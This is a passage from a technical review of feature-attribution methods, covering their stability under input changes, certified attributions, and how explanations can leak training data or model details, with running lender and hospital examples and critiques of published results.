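The objection is right about the gradient, but the gradient isn't suitable for every claim. Suppose the bank tells its first applicant, "A slightly higher score from agency B would not have changed your rating." This is true at (1.00, 0.99) and false at (1.00, 1.01), so a faithful answer has to change between these points. Suppose the bank instead tells her, "Your rating was due to agency A, not agency B." The gradient, (1, 0), seems to support this, but without agency A her rating would have been 0.99 instead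 of 1.00. The Shapley values, which divide the rating almost equally between the agencies, describe her situation better, and they are stable.

A tester can often find out whether the model or the attribution is unstable by replacing features at both inputs. In the bank's model, setting $a$ to 0 lowers the output by 0.01 for the first applicant and by nothing for the second, and setting $b$ to 0 does the reverse. Each effect changes by only 0.01 between applicants, while each gradient score changes by 1. The gradient is therefore a poor basis for a claim about what the rating depended on. If the effects had changed as much as the scores, the model would have been unstable, and the bank would have needed to repair it instead of choosing a steadier attribution method.

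Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, separate the two sources mathematically for methods that integrate along a path. Each step along the path changes the output by some amount, and the method divides that amount among the features using weights $w_i$ that depend on the gradient. With $\dot f$ for the rate at which the output changes along the path, a small change in the input alters the score of feature $i$ by approximately

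$$\Delta A_i \approx \int_0^1 \big( w_i\, \Delta \dot f + \Delta w_i\, \dot f \big)\, dt$$

The term with $\Delta \dot f$ comes from the model's response, which Myana and colleagues say a faithful method should reflect. The term with $\Delta w_i$ comes from changes in how the method divides the output. Their version of Integrated Gradients limits this second term. Across eleven networks it was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method, but its average lead on three faithfulness measures was only 0.44%. Those measures depend only on the ranking of the pixels, so they may miss some improvements, but the result is no reason to treat a large gain in stability as a gain in faithfulness. Myana and colleagues also warn that a method that suppresses variation in the gradient-dependent weights too strongly spreads the scores evenly and approaches the constant map, because those weights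 carry the information that distinguishes features.

### Agreement between attribution methods

Robustness can also mean that different methods explain the same prediction in the same way, but often they do not. The best-known evidence is the median rank correlation of less than 0.5 that Krishna and colleagues found. Sarpong and Commey add that two methods frequently agree only on coarse features and differ, sometimes sharply, on their order. Some of this disagreement arises only because the methods measure different things, as with the gradient and the Shapley values for the bank's first applicant.

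Agreement between methods can be just as hard to interpret as disagreement. The gradient and Integrated Gradients both assign all the importance to agency A for the first applicant and to the other agency for the second. Some methods are closely related mathematically. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT approaches Integrated Gradients when the input changes in small steps, and that one form of relevance propagation matches Gradient × Input on ReLU networks without constant terms. If a supplier shows that several such methods highlight the same part of an X-ray, a hospital should not count each map as independent evidence.

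The philosophers Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, combine both meanings of robustness in a set of criteria. Each method must first pass on its own. Let $z$ be an input together with the model's output, $X(z)$ the explanation, $d'$ a distance between cases and $d$ a distance between explanations. The method has to satisfy

$$d'(z_i, z_j) < \varepsilon \Rightarrow d\big(X(z_i), X(z_j)\big) < \delta, \qquad d'(z_i, z_j) > \varepsilon' \Rightarrow d\big(X(z_i), X(z_j)\big) > \delta'$$

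Similar cases must get similar explanations, and distinct cases must get distinct ones. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions, since two different applicants may well be refused for the same reason, and offer a weaker version that only requires identical explanations of distinct cases to be unlikely. Methods that pass must then agree with each other on the same case if they have the same explanatory goal. When two methods each explain a different case, and the cases are clearly different, their explanations should also differ.

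These criteria exclude the constant map, which would rank first on a test of stability alone. They do not exclude a method that returns the input image as its map. Such a method gives similar maps for similar images and different maps for different images, but it does not use the model. Schuster and Boge exclude it with a further condition that clearly different models must get different explanations. A stability test is of little use without the weight randomisation test, which checks this condition.

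Their proposal is conceptual, and the tolerances depend on the setting. They also concede that consistent explanations can be wrong, and that researchers have not yet measured how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with being correct. Failing the criteria is more informative than meeting them. If Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline give different factors for a refusal letter, the lender should not pick the more convenient list. It can check the disputed factors with the single-factor and pairwise tests it uses for faithfulness.

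## Making attributions more stable

A team that finds unstable attributions can change how it computes them or change the network. Changing the computation leaves the network's decisions as they were, while changing the network usually means retraining it and repeating the tests of accuracy and faithfulness. Either change can lower the measured sensitivity, but a better attack might still find a damaging input. Researchers have therefore also tried to prove limits on how much an attribution can change.

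### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an input and needs no retraining. Take the bank that rates applicants by the higher of two agency scores, $f = \max(a, b)$. At each noisy copy the gradient is (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which score is higher. If each score gets independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average for the first agency is

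$$P(a + \varepsilon_1 > b + \varepsilon_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a - b}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the averaged gradient moves from about (0.53, 0.47) at scores of (1.00, 0.99) to (0.47, 0.53) at (1.00, 1.01). The plain gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is about 18 times as far. The order of the two agencies still reverses, though, so a letter that named only the top one would still change.

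The average is also an estimate. With 50 copies, its standard error is about 0.07, which is more than the difference between the two applicants, so two runs for the same applicant can easily produce different orders. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 2,500 copies.

Wang and Kong (2024) measured how much averaging helps against an attacker in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*. They drew noise uniformly from a ball of radius 0.5 around each CIFAR-10 image, averaged the attributions of 300 noisy copies, and attacked that average. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the attributions before and after the attack, which is 1 if every pair of pixels keeps its order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

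| Training of the network | Gradient | Averaged gradient | Integrated Gradients | Averaged Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| For robust predictions (TRADES) | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| For stable attributions (IG-NORM) | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| For stable attributions (IGR) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

On the ordinary network, averaging more than doubled the correlation for Integrated Gradients but barely raised it for the gradient. On the other networks, it made no difference or slightly lowered the correlation. How the network was trained mattered far more. Averaging also takes a lot of computation for Integrated Gradients, since 300 copies with 50 steps each require 15,000 gradients per explanation.

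### Smoother activation functions

The jump in the bank's gradient comes from a kink, and a smoother activation function removes it. The usual replacement for ReLU is softplus,

$$\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. A smaller $\beta$ makes the rise more gradual. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show why this helps in a one-layer model $f = H(w \cdot x)$:

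$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \max |H''| \; \|w\|^2 \, \|x' - x\|$$

For softplus, the largest value of $H''$ is $\beta/4$. ReLU has no such limit because its slope jumps at zero. The corresponding bound for Integrated Gradients also grows with the distance between the input and the baseline.

The bank's model is the same as $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. Replacing ReLU with softplus at $\beta = 10$ means the gradient moves only from (0.52, 0.48) to (0.48, 0.52). This is similar to the result with noise but takes only one backward pass. But the first applicant's rating rises from 1.00 to 1.06. If the bank uses the softened model only for explanations, it explains a model that did not make the decision. Using it for decisions too would mean checking the ratings again.

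The damage can be much worse in a deep network. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with a smoother function, its accuracy fell to chance. Using the smoother function from the start of training avoids most of this damage. Vision transformers normally have a smooth activation function already, so they have less to gain from the change.

### Curvature penalties and adversarial training

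A more direct remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda\, \|\nabla_x \log P_y\|^2$$

Here $P_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers call this curvature regularisation, but the formula penalises the size of the gradient and affects curvature indirectly. In a confident classifier, the second derivatives of the log-probability consist largely of products of first derivatives, so smaller gradients usually mean less curvature. The drawback is that training takes more computation, because every step has to differentiate a gradient.

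Adversarial training searches for a small change to each training input that raises the loss as much as possible, then trains the network on the changed input. Sharpness-aware minimisation does the same with changes to the weights. Both need extra passes through the network at every training step.

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks with each remedy on Imagenette. Sensitivity is again the worst change they found in the gradient's direction.

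| Training | Cost per step | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smoother activation from the start | About the same | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Gradient penalty | About four times as long | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | Extra passes | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
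| Sharpness-aware minimisation | Extra passes | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Larger learning rate | About the same | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

On Imagenette, the gradient penalty gave the highest accuracy on both networks. Results were less consistent on the smaller images of CIFAR-10, where the same kind of penalty raised a ResNet-18's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.57, while adversarial training lowered it to 0.18. A team therefore cannot choose a remedy from the Imagenette results alone.

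### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy in that comparison, but the changes to the training images were extremely small. Bhusal and colleagues used larger ones, up to a tenth of the pixel range on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the cost was plain. They also tested an addition. After the network's first block, each feature map $A$ passes through a blurring filter $G$ and a learned layer that mixes the maps, and the network adds the result to the original:

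$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1 \times 1}\big(G(A)\big)$$

The blur is meant to suppress abrupt local changes, which would otherwise carry through to the input gradient. Each cell in the table lists the results for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order.

| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
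| Output-side instability, gradient | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |
| Output-side instability, Integrated Gradients | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

The attribution maps became less sensitive to random noise, and smoothing reduced that sensitivity further. But accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on the two sets of small images and by almost 30 on Imagenette, a loss few hospitals would accept for more stable maps.

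The instability rows use a different measure, the relative change in the attribution divided by the change in the logits. By this measure, adversarial training made attributions less stable. Smoothing restored some of the stability, but every smoothed network in the table was still less stable than the ordinarily trained one. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, however, another table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36, which would be slightly better than ordinary training. Some of the apparent harm may come from the measure, because adversarial training makes the logits change less and pushes many attribution scores close to zero, and the measure divides by both.

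The benefit of smoothing on Imagenette is also uncertain. With the paper's settings, the "Gaussian" filter gives nearly equal weight to all nine cells, so it is almost the same as the plain averaging filter that Bhusal and colleagues tested separately. Yet the gradient's instability was 2.77 with one filter and 2.52 with the other. Since two nearly identical filters differed by 0.25, an improvement from 2.88 to 2.77 could easily be due to chance in training.

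To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring pixels with noisy blends of their neighbours and recorded the drop in the model's performance, so a higher score is better. For the gradient, the smoothed network scored higher than the ordinary one on all three datasets, with the largest rise on Imagenette, from 0.13 to 0.19. For Integrated Gradients, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.38 on Imagenette, but fell from 0.32 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training alone scored 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST, so most of the decrease came with the smoothing.

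They also showed gradient maps of 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who did not know which network had produced which map. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average ratings were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. The average ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. In side-by-side comparisons, 58% found the smoothed version easiest to understand.

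These ratings are not evidence that the maps were right, since the students had no way to check them against the network. One student praised a map because it "better matches the object", which is a judgement of plausibility. The trust ratings are worrying because the students trusted the network with ordinary training least, even though it was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the other two.

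### Training with a larger learning rate

According to Mehrpanah and colleagues, a team can get much of the benefit of a gradient penalty by changing one number. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard training procedure, moves the weights step by step against the gradient of the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. Suppose that near its minimum the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is a weight and $\lambda$ the curvature. One step turns $\theta$ into $(1 - \eta\lambda)\theta$, which shrinks towards 0 only if

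$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

With a learning rate of 0.005, training can settle in a minimum with a curvature of almost 400, but with a learning rate of 0.5, the curvature has to be below 4. A large learning rate therefore drives training out of sharp minima. This effect is strongest at the edge of stability, just before training breaks down.

This limit applies to curvature in the weights, whereas attributions depend on curvature in the inputs. The two are connected because a network multiplies one by the other. In the one-layer model, the gradient is $H'w$ with respect to the input and $H'x$ with respect to the weights, so a model that is insensitive to its weights tends to be insensitive to its input as well. For deep networks, Mehrpanah and colleagues combine two earlier results:

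$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{\max}(G_x)\big] \le \frac{1}{c}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta)\big] \le \frac{2}{c\,\eta}$$

$G_x$ and $G_\theta$ approximate the curvature in the inputs and in the weights. The left side is the curvature in the most sharply curved input direction, and the trace adds up the curvature over all the weights. The factor $c$ depends on the sizes of the weights and the signals in each layer. In the one-layer model, it is $\|x\|^2 / \|w\|^2$.

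According to their proposition, if two networks are trained by SGD at different constant learning rates, the one with the larger rate has, on average, the same or lower maximum input curvature. They assume that training is stable and close to convergence, that the loss is twice differentiable in both weights and inputs, and that $c$ does not fall as the learning rate rises. They checked the last assumption on a small network for handwritten digits.

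The proof has a gap because lowering the ceiling on curvature does not necessarily lower the curvature itself. With $c = 1$, for example, the ceiling could fall from 10 to 4 while the actual curvature rises from 1 to 3. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the distance between the ceiling and the actual value shrinks as the learning rate grows, but in this example it shrinks from 9 to 1 and the curvature still rises. The proposition is a plausible explanation of the mechanism, but the evidence for the remedy comes from the experiments.

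When the researchers raised the learning rate for ResNet-50 from 0.005 to 0.5, accuracy rose by 6 points and the sensitivity of the gradient fell from 0.61 to 0.10. The worst change they found therefore turned the attribution by about 6 degrees instead of 35. The sensitivity of Integrated Gradients halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. The transformer became unstable at a single high rate, so they used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for its final classifier. They compared networks at similar training loss, so the difference does not simply reflect how far training had progressed.

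However, the comparison probably overstates the method's benefit. The researchers chose the low learning rate so that models could train with every remedy, and the jump in accuracy suggests that it was too low for ordinary training as well. A team whose learning rate is already well tuned may gain little.

The gains were also smaller or absent with less data. For a small transformer trained on STL-10, another set of small photographs, the sensitivity of gradients fell only from 0.69 to 0.65, and the sensitivity of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.39 to 0.47. The theory does not cover optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight, such as Adam, and the experiments trained every network from scratch. The researchers recorded accuracy and training time but did not test faithfulness. Still, training at several learning rates takes little enough compute to try before adding a penalty that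 makes training take four times as long.

### Why attention weights behave differently

Transformer users often read attention weights as an explanation. A softmax produces these weights, so in each layer a token's weights on the other tokens are positive and add up to 1. They are not derivatives of the output, so lower input curvature does not necessarily make them stable.

Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that attention maps can change less when attention has to stay evenly spread. They measure this spread by entropy, $-\sum_j A_j \log A_j$, which is highest when the attention weights $A_j$ are all equal. With two tokens, the weights can in principle move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the layer's entropy cannot fall below 0.67, each weight stays between about 0.4 and 0.6, and the largest possible move is about 0.28. A larger learning rate tends to loosen this limit by enlarging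 the weight matrices that produce the attention scores, which lets the layer concentrate its attention on fewer tokens.

In the transformer with ordinary softmax attention, the larger learning rate raised the sensitivity of attention rollout from 0.12 to 0.35, and that of the attention maps averaged over all layers from 0.03 to 0.11. The gradient penalty had a similar effect. Adversarial training lowered the sensitivity of rollout slightly, to 0.10, but it also raised the average entropy from 5.26 to 5.27, the maximum for that network. The attention maps were therefore stable largely because they gave nearly every part of the image the same weight, and such maps are of no use to a clinician.

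The researchers then removed the softmax normalisation to test their explanation. In this version, the larger learning rate reduced the sensitivity of rollout from 0.29 to 0.17. This supports their explanation, but 0.17 is still worse than the ordinary transformer's 0.12. The improvement also appeared with only one of the activation functions they tried, and sensitivity rose for a method that combines attention with gradients. A hospital could not apply the change to a pretrained transformer without retraining it. Mehrpanah and colleagues present the modified attention as a way to check the theory and do not recommend it as a final solution.

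### A lower bound for averaged attributions

The results so far depend on how well the testers searched for damaging inputs. A certificate replaces the search with a proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the attribution by more than a stated amount.

Wang and Kong propose one for attributions averaged over a ball of radius $r$ around the input. If an attacker shifts the input slightly, the new ball overlaps the old one, and the two averages can differ only because of the parts that do not overlap. They measure the change by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two attributions point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With $h(x)$ for the averaged attribution, they claim that the similarity is at least

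$$T = \frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2 + M^2 V_U^2 / V_S^2}}$$

$M$ is the largest possible size of the original attribution, $V_S$ is the volume of one ball, and $V_U$ is the volume that lies in only one of the two balls. Larger balls overlap more and should give a better guarantee.

The formula as printed fails in a simple case. The function $f = -|x - 1|$ has a gradient of +1 below $x = 1$ and −1 above it. With a radius of 1, the averaged gradient is +1 at $x = 0$ and −1 at $x = 2$. The cosine similarity between them is therefore −1, which is below the formula's lower bound of 0.45.

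The overlap does prove that the averaged attribution moves by at most $D = M V_U / V_S$. If $D$ is smaller than $\|h(x)\|$, the cosine similarity is at least $\sqrt{1 - D^2/\|h(x)\|^2}$. If $D$ is larger, this argument gives no guarantee. $D$ is larger whenever the printed formula gives a value below 0.71, and every value Wang and Kong tabulate is below 0.71. Their highest is 0.64, for handwritten digits and a network trained for stable attributions. Their highest for ImageNet photographs is 0.30, which even at face value would allow the attribution to turn by 72 degrees.

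The underlying difficulty is the number of pixels. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for each value in a 224 × 224 colour image, two balls of radius 3.5 with centres 0.5 apart share practically no volume. Wang and Kong also attacked 200,000 images for each setting on handwritten digits and never got below their claimed limit. This search is useful evidence that real attributions are steadier than the worst case, but it doesn't prove it.

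### Certifying one pixel at a time

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to certify whether a pixel is among the most important ones, and it works with any attribution method.

1. Choose a percentage $K$. In any map, label the top $K$% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image 100 times, and compute and label a new map each time.
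3. Certify a pixel's label if the samples show, with high confidence, that it has a probability above $\tau$. Otherwise, leave the pixel uncertified.

The certificate holds for any change to the image whose total length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the function $\Phi$ used above. With the default settings, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.75)$ is 0.674 and the radius is 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10. The formula follows from the worst that a shift of the noise can do. A change of length $\ell$ can lower a probability of 0.75 to $\Phi(0.674 - \ell/\sigma)$ at most, and this reaches one half when $\ell = R$. Up to that point, the label remains the more likely one.

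A radius of 0.10 is very small for a photograph. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, an attacker can change only about 650 of the 150,528 values by one step each. The random noise that disrupted attributions in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment moved values by up to 8 steps each. If every value moved by the full 8 steps, the noise would have a length of about 12, which is 120 times the radius.

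More noise gives a larger radius, but most methods then certify fewer pixels. A higher $\tau$ also requires more samples. At $\tau = 0.95$, Anani and colleagues could not certify any pixels with 100 samples. Even a pixel that received the same label in all 100 would not qualify, because if the true probability of that label were exactly 0.95, this result would still occur 0.6% of the time, and they allow an error of only 0.1%.

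They tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images that two of the networks had classified confidently. They could certify almost nothing in the input-pixel maps from the gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Relevance propagation and RISE did much better. RISE hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output. It needs no gradients, but it ran the network on 6,000 masked versions of every noisy copy, or 600,000 runs per certified map.

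Every method had more certified pixels when it scored the coarser cells of the network's last spatial layer. At that layer, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation had the highest certification rates on the convolutional networks. To check whether these maps were meaningful, the researchers joined four photographs of different classes into a grid and measured how many of the certified important pixels fell in the photograph of the class being explained. The two methods did no better than chance because they produced almost the same grid-like pattern for any image.

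A faithfulness test did not expose them. Deleting the certified pixels sharply lowered the network's confidence, probably because the pattern of holes disrupted the network. Grad-CAM, by contrast, located the right photograph well on the convolutional networks. On the vision transformer, Grad-CAM and its relatives did poorly, but RISE still did well.

The share of certified pixels can also mislead because it combines pixels certified as important with those certified as unimportant. When $K$ is 5%, a method could certify 90% of an image as unimportant and no pixels as important. A hospital should ask for the two shares separately.

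### Using a certificate

Both approaches certify the averaged or majority-vote map, so an organisation that relies on a certificate has to show users that map, not the original. A certified map does not guarantee a stable prediction. Unless the hospital certifies the classifier separately, a small change to the input could reverse the diagnosis while the certified pixels stayed the same. Certification does not establish faithfulness either, as the grid-like patterns show, so faithfulness has to be tested on the certified map itself.

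Certificates may be more practical for a lender than for a hospital, because an attacker has only ten factors to change instead of 150,528 pixel values. Suppose the imaginary lender rescales its five money amounts so that each has a standard deviation of 1, and a 1% change in any of them is at most 0.04 on that scale. Changing all five by 1% then moves the input by a distance of at most 0.04 × √5, or about 0.09, which is within the radius of 0.10. The lender could add noise to the amounts 100 times, record which factors it would name each time, and certify those that appear often enough.

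With 10,000 gradients per attribution, this takes a million gradients per letter, which is feasible for a small network. The certificate would cover every combination of 1% changes, including those that the lender's stability test doesn't try. It would not cover a change in the number of missed payments, because the lender adds no noise to that factor.

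## Limiting what explanations reveal about training data and the model

A stable and faithful attribution can still reveal information that a hospital or lender meant to keep private. The imaginary lender's decision is only one bit of information, "approved" or "refused". But the gradient for the refused applicant is 1 for income, −1 for debt and 0 for missed payments, so a single explanation reveals the exact weights of income and debt.

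*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and describes how much gradients help someone copy a network. In one experiment, Milli and colleagues copied a small network for handwritten digits to 95% accuracy with 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 queries using labels alone. With larger image networks, gradients still reduced the number of queries about tenfold. However, one method that started without any data needed 2.5 million queries even with gradients, and 20 million without them, to reach 81% accuracy on small photographs.

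### What each attack exposes

Membership inference exposes whether a person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a particular disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Model extraction produces a working copy of the model. This mainly threatens trade secrets, but a copy can also make attacks on personal data easier.

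Model inversion exposes all of a record or one hidden attribute. The record may belong to the person who received the explanation, even if the model never trained on it. In the lender's example, the Integrated Gradients score for debt is −1 because the applicant owes €1,000 more than the baseline applicant. Anyone who finds her scores and knows the baseline and the weight can work out that she owes €2,000. Oksuz and colleagues similarly report that exact Shapley values can reveal the whole input to a linear model.

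*Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (2022) examined whether Integrated Gradients scores reveal race and sex when the model receives neither. On US census data, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.94 for race and 0.82 for sex. Always guessing a group that makes up 85% of the records also gives an F1 of 0.92, so these scores need to be compared with a baseline. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the explanations revealed more than predictions alone. Features such as occupation can stand in for the missing attribute, so removing it from the model does not guarantee that this will prevent the explanations from revealing it.

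### Why gradients reveal membership

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested whether the variance of an explanation's scores distinguishes training records from other records. Half of the records tested came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on training data / new data | Gradient attack better than 50%? |
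|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% / 75% | Yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% / 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 97% / 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3,072 | 93% / 53% | No |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 64% / 61% | No |
| Adult (US census) | 14, expanded to 104 | 85% / 85% | No |

Their explanation is that training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records. Close to the boundary, a small change in a feature can move the predicted probability a long way, so the gradient has large and widely spread values. For a simple model whose probability $P$ is the logistic function of a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, the gradient is

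$$\nabla P = P(1 - P)\, w$$

The factor $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so a small gradient indicates a confident prediction. An overfitted network is more likely to make confident predictions on records it was trained on.

The Hospital and Adult networks were hardly overfitted, which may be why the attack failed on them. The photograph networks were heavily overfitted, but their gradients varied too much from image to image for the variance to be useful. In artificial data, gradient size was almost unrelated to membership in the training data with up to about 100 features, but a relationship appeared between 1,000 and 10,000 features. A lender whose model uses ten factors and works as well on new applicants as on its training data is probably at less risk than a hospital whose model uses thousands of features. Even if an attack has low average accuracy, it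 could still identify a few people's records as training data with confidence.

Shokri and colleagues found no sign that the explanation helped an attacker who also knew the model's loss, which measures how wrong each prediction was. The extra risk from explanations is therefore likely to be greatest when a service releases little else.

### Other attribution methods and stronger attacks

In tests by Shokri and colleagues, Integrated Gradients leaked about as much as the plain gradient, while SmoothGrad and LIME did not leak measurably. However, the LIME test was small, and the gradient attack also failed on the Purchase data under the same conditions. The researchers suspected that SmoothGrad and LIME protect privacy because they query the model on unrealistic inputs, which can also make their explanations less faithful.

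Later researchers measured the share of training records an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other records. Guessing would identify 0.1%. In *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024) applied this measure to vision transformers they had fine-tuned on several image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the 2019 attack identified only 0.12% of training records from absolute gradients, while their own attack identified 9.3%. Their attack also identified 2.6% from Integrated Gradients and 0.6% from a gradient-based version of SHAP. On photographs of food, it identified 21%, 4.4% and 0.6%, respectively. Integrated Gradients leaked less than the gradient in these tests, but a supplier that had tested only the 2019 attack would have concluded that both were safe.

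### Leakage before and after hardening

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods for leakage about training data, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic signs. They then tried to reduce the leakage without retraining the network. For methods with adjustable settings, they searched for settings that leaked less. For the others, they clipped extreme scores, set weak ones to zero and added random noise. The table gives the share of training records identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

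| Method | CIFAR-10: before → after | Traffic signs: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 5.24% → 0.06% | 5.84% → 0% |
| Gradient × Input | 2.40% → 0.18% | 46.37% → 0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.88% → 0.34% | 43.52% → 15.88% |
| SmoothGrad | 10.38% → 0.84% | 6.31% → 0.76% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 10.94% → 1.34% | 6.64% → 0% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.95% → 0% | 0.39% → 0% |
| SHAP | 5.04% → 0% | 28.83% → 0.29% |
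| LIME | 10.26% → 0.12% | 21.52% → 0.13% |

SmoothGrad and LIME were among the leakier methods on CIFAR-10, though they had seemed safe in 2019. Integrated Gradients still leaked heavily on traffic signs after hardening.

The figures before hardening may overstate the risk. Ben Hmida and colleagues reported the best of 20 attack runs, and they prepared the attack with non-members from a different distribution than the training data. The attack may therefore have learned partly to distinguish two kinds of image rather than to recognise training records. When they used the same distribution for both, seven methods leaked only 0.07% to 0.52% on CIFAR-10.

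It is also uncertain how much hardening the maps reduces explanation quality. The researchers report an average "utility loss" of 3.3%, but this is the rise in worst-case sensitivity, averaged over only the eight of 45 cases in which sensitivity rose. The largest rise was 8.4%. Low sensitivity does not establish that a map is faithful, since a blank map would be perfectly stable and leak nothing. The researchers did not use infidelity because its values differed too much between methods, so the study does not show how much faithfulness the hardened maps lost.

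The individual steps also affected stability differently. On traffic signs, clipping alone lowered the leakage of absolute gradients from 5.48% to 1.72% and made them slightly more stable. Setting weak scores to zero removed the measured leakage but more than doubled the sensitivity. For SHAP, dividing the image into fewer and larger regions improved privacy but reduced stability. A hospital that alters its maps to reduce leakage needs to repeat its faithfulness tests on the maps it will show.

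### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any training result only slightly. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise. A smaller privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection.

The guarantee limits every membership attack, including those that use explanations computed from the model. If $\delta$ is the small probability that the guarantee fails, the definition implies

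$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can identify at most about 0.27% of the training records. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the formula gives almost 300%, which sets no limit, so only testing can show any protection at that setting.

Ben Hmida and colleagues used values of 8 to 10 for comparison. Private training reduced the model's utility by 10% on CIFAR-10, 8% on CIFAR-100 and 2.5% on traffic signs. On traffic signs, it reduced the leakage of Integrated Gradients to 0.39%, compared with 15.88% after hardening, but LIME still leaked 18.47% and SHAP 8.23%.

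Starting from a network already trained on public data reduces the accuracy lost to private training. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned such networks privately, the models stayed accurate and the strongest attack did little better than guessing. Chen (2026) also argues in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* that public pretraining helps, but shows that DP-SGD's noise can make a network learn features unrelated to the classes. This makes its predictions easier to attack, so a team that adopts private training should repeat its stability tests.

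Huang and colleagues did not measure explanation quality. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) found that explanations from private and non-private models were "largely uncorrelated". This result is worrying, but it does not prove that the private model's explanations are unfaithful, because the two models are different networks. Two non-private networks trained separately can also give very different attributions, so the comparison needs such a pair as a baseline. The tester should then check faithfulness on the private network itself.

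*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that private training also does not protect the person who receives the explanation. Adding noise to the explanation can protect her data, but she would then get a different explanation each time she asked. The lender could generate one noisy explanation and store it, but the noise might still have changed which factors the explanation named, which would be hard to reconcile with the duty to explain the procedure "actually applied".

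### How explanations reach an attacker

Oksuz and colleagues found no family of explanation methods that was always unsafe and no defence that always worked. Much depends on how the attacker obtains the explanation, and the paper distinguishes five routes that each need their own controls.

| Route | Main controls |
|---|---|
| The service returns an explanation to the person who asks | Release less detail; limit queries per verified person |
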